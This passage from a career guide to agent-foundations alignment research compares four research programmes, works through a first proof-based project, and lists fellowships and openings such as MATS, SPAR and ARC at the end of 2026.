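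This division of labour may not last. Resolution points out that anyone who believes in human-level AI must also believe that machines can acquire research judgment, and it plans to collect data from human experts to help machines do so. Gillen says the new team joined Resolution partly to speed up its research with AI, but isn't sure how much this will help. ARC already relies heavily on AI assistance and, according to *Returning to ARC*, wants to hire someone to automate its research as quickly as possible.

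For a newcomer, the ability to read proofs critically has become more valuable because there are more proofs to read, while skill at long calculations has become less valuable. The post that opens *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes amateurs getting proofs of major theorems by asking AI models for them. A commenter replies that the big breakthroughs have so far come from strong professionals, who know which results are important.

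### Comparing the four programmes

The hours below come from the timetables given earlier, with the mathematics graduate first and the programmer second. The other entries are rough judgments.

| Programme | How precise the open problems are | How a wrong idea comes to light | Hours of study | Possible supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | Several exact conjectures | A computer search finds a counterexample, often within hours | 160 / 540 | Gillen's team, once it takes juniors |
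| UDT and tiling | Often a search for the right assumptions | A small decision problem exposes some errors in a day, but a useless assumption can survive for years | 220 / 620 | Demski |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | The central question has no formal definition, but ARC's estimation problems are exact | An experiment or a score shows it within days | 280 / 670 | ARC |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Exact and hard | A proof fails, often after weeks | 320 / 960 | Kosoy, or a university group in learning theory |

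Natural abstractions is the easiest programme for most people to start with. The definitions fit on a page, and a newcomer can test a conjecture about all pairs of variables on pairs where each variable takes only two or three values.

Infra-Bayesianism also has precisely stated problems. *Learning Theory*, a list of research questions from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), includes one that cites Kosoy's work. The problem is to find a computable prior that favours simple hypotheses and lets an agent calculate both its best plan and its regret in time polynomial in the length of the description. This is far too hard for a first project, but it shows a student what the smaller results are for. Kosoy is both a research lead and a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion, an Israeli university, and does the same research in both roles. This suggests that students could also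 look for supervision from learning theorists, who can check a regret bound even if they have never heard of infra-Bayesianism.

UDT and tiling depend most on philosophical judgment. Demski, who supervises students on when one reasoner should trust another, says an applicant's fit is roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. A philosopher with almost no mathematics would probably struggle to produce or evaluate proofs, and a mathematician with no philosophy might not see which assumptions and theorems are interesting. Demski wants applicants who can read and write proofs and have some fluency with probability and expected utility, and considers familiarity with logical induction a big plus.

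In eliciting latent knowledge, a newcomer has to choose between the original problem and the mathematics that ARC now works on. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visitor's account, describes ARC's daily work as "astonishingly concrete", with much of it consisting of arguments about combinatorics at a whiteboard. ARC also supervises students closely. Each meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not uncommon, according to MATS, the fellowship programme that places them there.

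Fast feedback should be a major factor in a first choice. A beginner will have many wrong ideas, and someone who learns that an idea is wrong on the same day can try fifty in a year. This favours natural abstractions and ARC's estimation problems. Infra-Bayesianism makes sense for someone who already knows analysis, and UDT for someone who already argues about decision theory.

### A first project, step by step

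The project should begin with a published proof, such as the proof that a mediator determines every redundant variable. The student writes it out from memory, finds where it uses each assumption, and then weakens one assumption or builds one small example.

The exact theorem requires f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always to be equal. Suppose instead that they disagree with probability ε. For a fixed value λ of the mediator, let pᵢ be the chance that f₁(X₁) takes its ith value and qᵢ the chance that f₂(X₂) does. The two are independent given the mediator, so

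$$\Pr[f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) \mid \Lambda = \lambda] = \sum_i p_i q_i \le \max_i p_i$$

The last step works because the qᵢ add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the pᵢ. The largest pᵢ is the chance that someone who knows λ will guess f₁(X₁) correctly. Averaging over λ shows that anyone who knows the mediator can guess f₁(X₁) with an error probability of at most ε.

The next step is to use a small example to check whether the bound can be improved. If two fair bits agree 90% of the time and the second bit is the mediator, the best guess at the first bit is wrong exactly 10% of the time, so no better bound holds in general.

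This small result is probably not new, and an AI model could prove it in seconds. But it gives a student a real question about definitions to take to a researcher, namely whether a theory of shared concepts should measure errors in bits or by the probability of a wrong guess. Wentworth and Lorell use bits. In the earlier counterexample, where a long string is occasionally erased, the error in bits grows with the length of the string, but the probability of a wrong guess does not. On the other hand, a guess that is right 99% of the time can still leave a lot of information missing in the other 1%.

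The student-built infra-Bayesian agent from the 2026 workshop paper is a good model for a project that builds something. Aryal and colleagues kept the code small by choosing stateless problems, and they checked the agent against an ordinary Bayesian one in a case where the two should agree. Their choice of Bayesian agents for comparison was weaker, so someone planning a similar experiment should show a critic the list of comparisons before running the experiment.

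ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge is an example of a project with a ready-made problem. Contestants write an algorithm that reads the weights of a random network and estimates its average output, and a program scores the error under a fixed limit on computation. ARC began with networks 256 units wide and eight hidden layers deep because some versions of its own method had done worse than plain sampling at that depth. Contestants may use any method and as much help from AI models as they like. ARC offers one kind of prize for the best score and another for its favourite algorithmic idea, which contestants must explain in a report. It also warns that the program that counts operations is easy to cheat, so a surprisingly good score may come from a bug.

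According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the second phase offered $100,000 in prizes, in addition to $50,000 for the first. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and written reports were due a week later. The problem is still a good exercise without the prizes. A student could start by reproducing the estimate and the true answer in the earlier two-layer example, then try to improve the estimate for slightly larger networks, checking it against the result of running the network on random inputs.

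The write-up should be early and short. It needs the claim in one sentence, the proof, an example that satisfies every assumption, and an example where the conclusion fails because one assumption is missing. MATS says that theory mentors care less about an applicant's background than about demonstrated ability to do hard formal work, ideally with writing they can read.

Most researchers are more likely to answer one precise question from a stranger than a request for general feedback. LessWrong is the usual place to publish, and readers there have found several errors in this field's proofs. Checking someone else's proof is also a good first project. For example, Harwood and Gillen reopened a conjecture by checking a proof about natural latents.

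### How first projects go wrong

Some people never stop preparing, because the reading lists can fill several years and another textbook feels safer than a problem that might have no answer. Setting a date for the first attempt helps, even if the attempt fails. A month without a new example or lemma is a good reason to stop and ask for advice.

Other students invent their own notation, which feels like progress. Each new symbol takes effort to learn, and most readers will give up. If an idea is new, the student should be able to state a special case of it in ordinary probability.

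The hardest mistake to notice is a theorem whose assumptions contain its conclusion. One test is to ask how someone could check each assumption for a particular agent without already knowing the conclusion. The Policy Coordination assumption fails this test. To check it, someone would have to find every policy at least as good as the agent's own and confirm that the agent rates each of those policies' actions at least as highly as its own. By then they would already know that the agent isn't missing a better policy it could reach by modifying itself.

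A problem can also be bad from the start. Levine's survey for mathematicians now has a companion public collection of open problems, arranged in eight research agendas. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, Levine explains that Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of these problems while the survey was being written. The collection is useful to browse, but a beginner should ask a researcher whether a problem is well posed before spending months on it.

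### Where MIRI's researchers went

MIRI's Agent Foundations team left in June 2024 to work independently. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as a separate group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, but decided against both. Three of its best-known researchers, Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, now work together again at Resolution, with Gillen and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen lists their current projects as a theory of concepts, trust between agents, and better foundations for game theory. Before joining, Gillen worried that Resolution's work on automating alignment research might also help make AI more capable. The team doesn't want its move there to be taken as an endorsement of everything Resolution does.

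Resolution's founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution has far more money than agent foundations has usually had. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and computing needs, and that a small part will go to alignment research elsewhere. But Resolution doesn't plan to recruit people who still need much mentoring, and admits that competing for experienced researchers may leave fewer opportunities for newcomers. Gillen's team wants more experienced people first, with interns and junior researchers later.

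### Ways in at the end of 2026

Most of the structured schemes have just closed their applications or are between rounds. MATS is the main full-time one. According to its application page, theory applicants skip the coding tests and go straight to choosing mentors, and earlier rejections don't count against anyone. The winter fellowship pays $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel, according to the MATS announcement. A separate MATS residency supports researchers who already have their own agenda.

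SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote, so it suits people with jobs. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* lists a commitment of 5 to 20 hours a week. SPAR had more than 130 projects in spring 2026. AI Safety Camp puts people into online teams to work on projects it has already selected.

| Scheme | Length | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship | 12 weeks, 19 January to 10 April 2027 | Applications closed on 6 September |
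| MATS residency | 6 to 24 months | Winter 2027 intake closed on 31 October |
| SPAR | 3 months | Last spring's applications ran from 17 December to 14 January, so a 2027 round may open soon |
| AI Safety Camp | 3 months | Last year's team applications closed on 23 November; the organisers have been raising money for a twelfth camp |
| Iliad Intensive | 1 month | Last described intake was April 2026; the course materials are public |

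Smaller events include a 2026 seminar in the Czech Republic, to which AFFINE brought thirty fellows. Demski was one of the mentors, and the organisers have sought funding for another seminar.

ARC offers the clearest opening for someone who can already do the mathematics. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC will hold another hiring round for researchers within a few months and is taking expressions of interest in the meantime. According to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, the usual route is a ten-week visit that can turn into a permanent job, and ARC especially wants people from mathematics, computer science and theoretical physics.

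Kosoy's group is harder to join. The job offers, prize and mentorship call on Kosoy's LessWrong page were marked closed by mid-2025, so the best approach is probably to send a short result related to an open problem. The team whose members helped found Resolution ran AISI's £30 million Alignment Project. Anyone hoping for a grant from the project should check that a call is open before writing a proposal.
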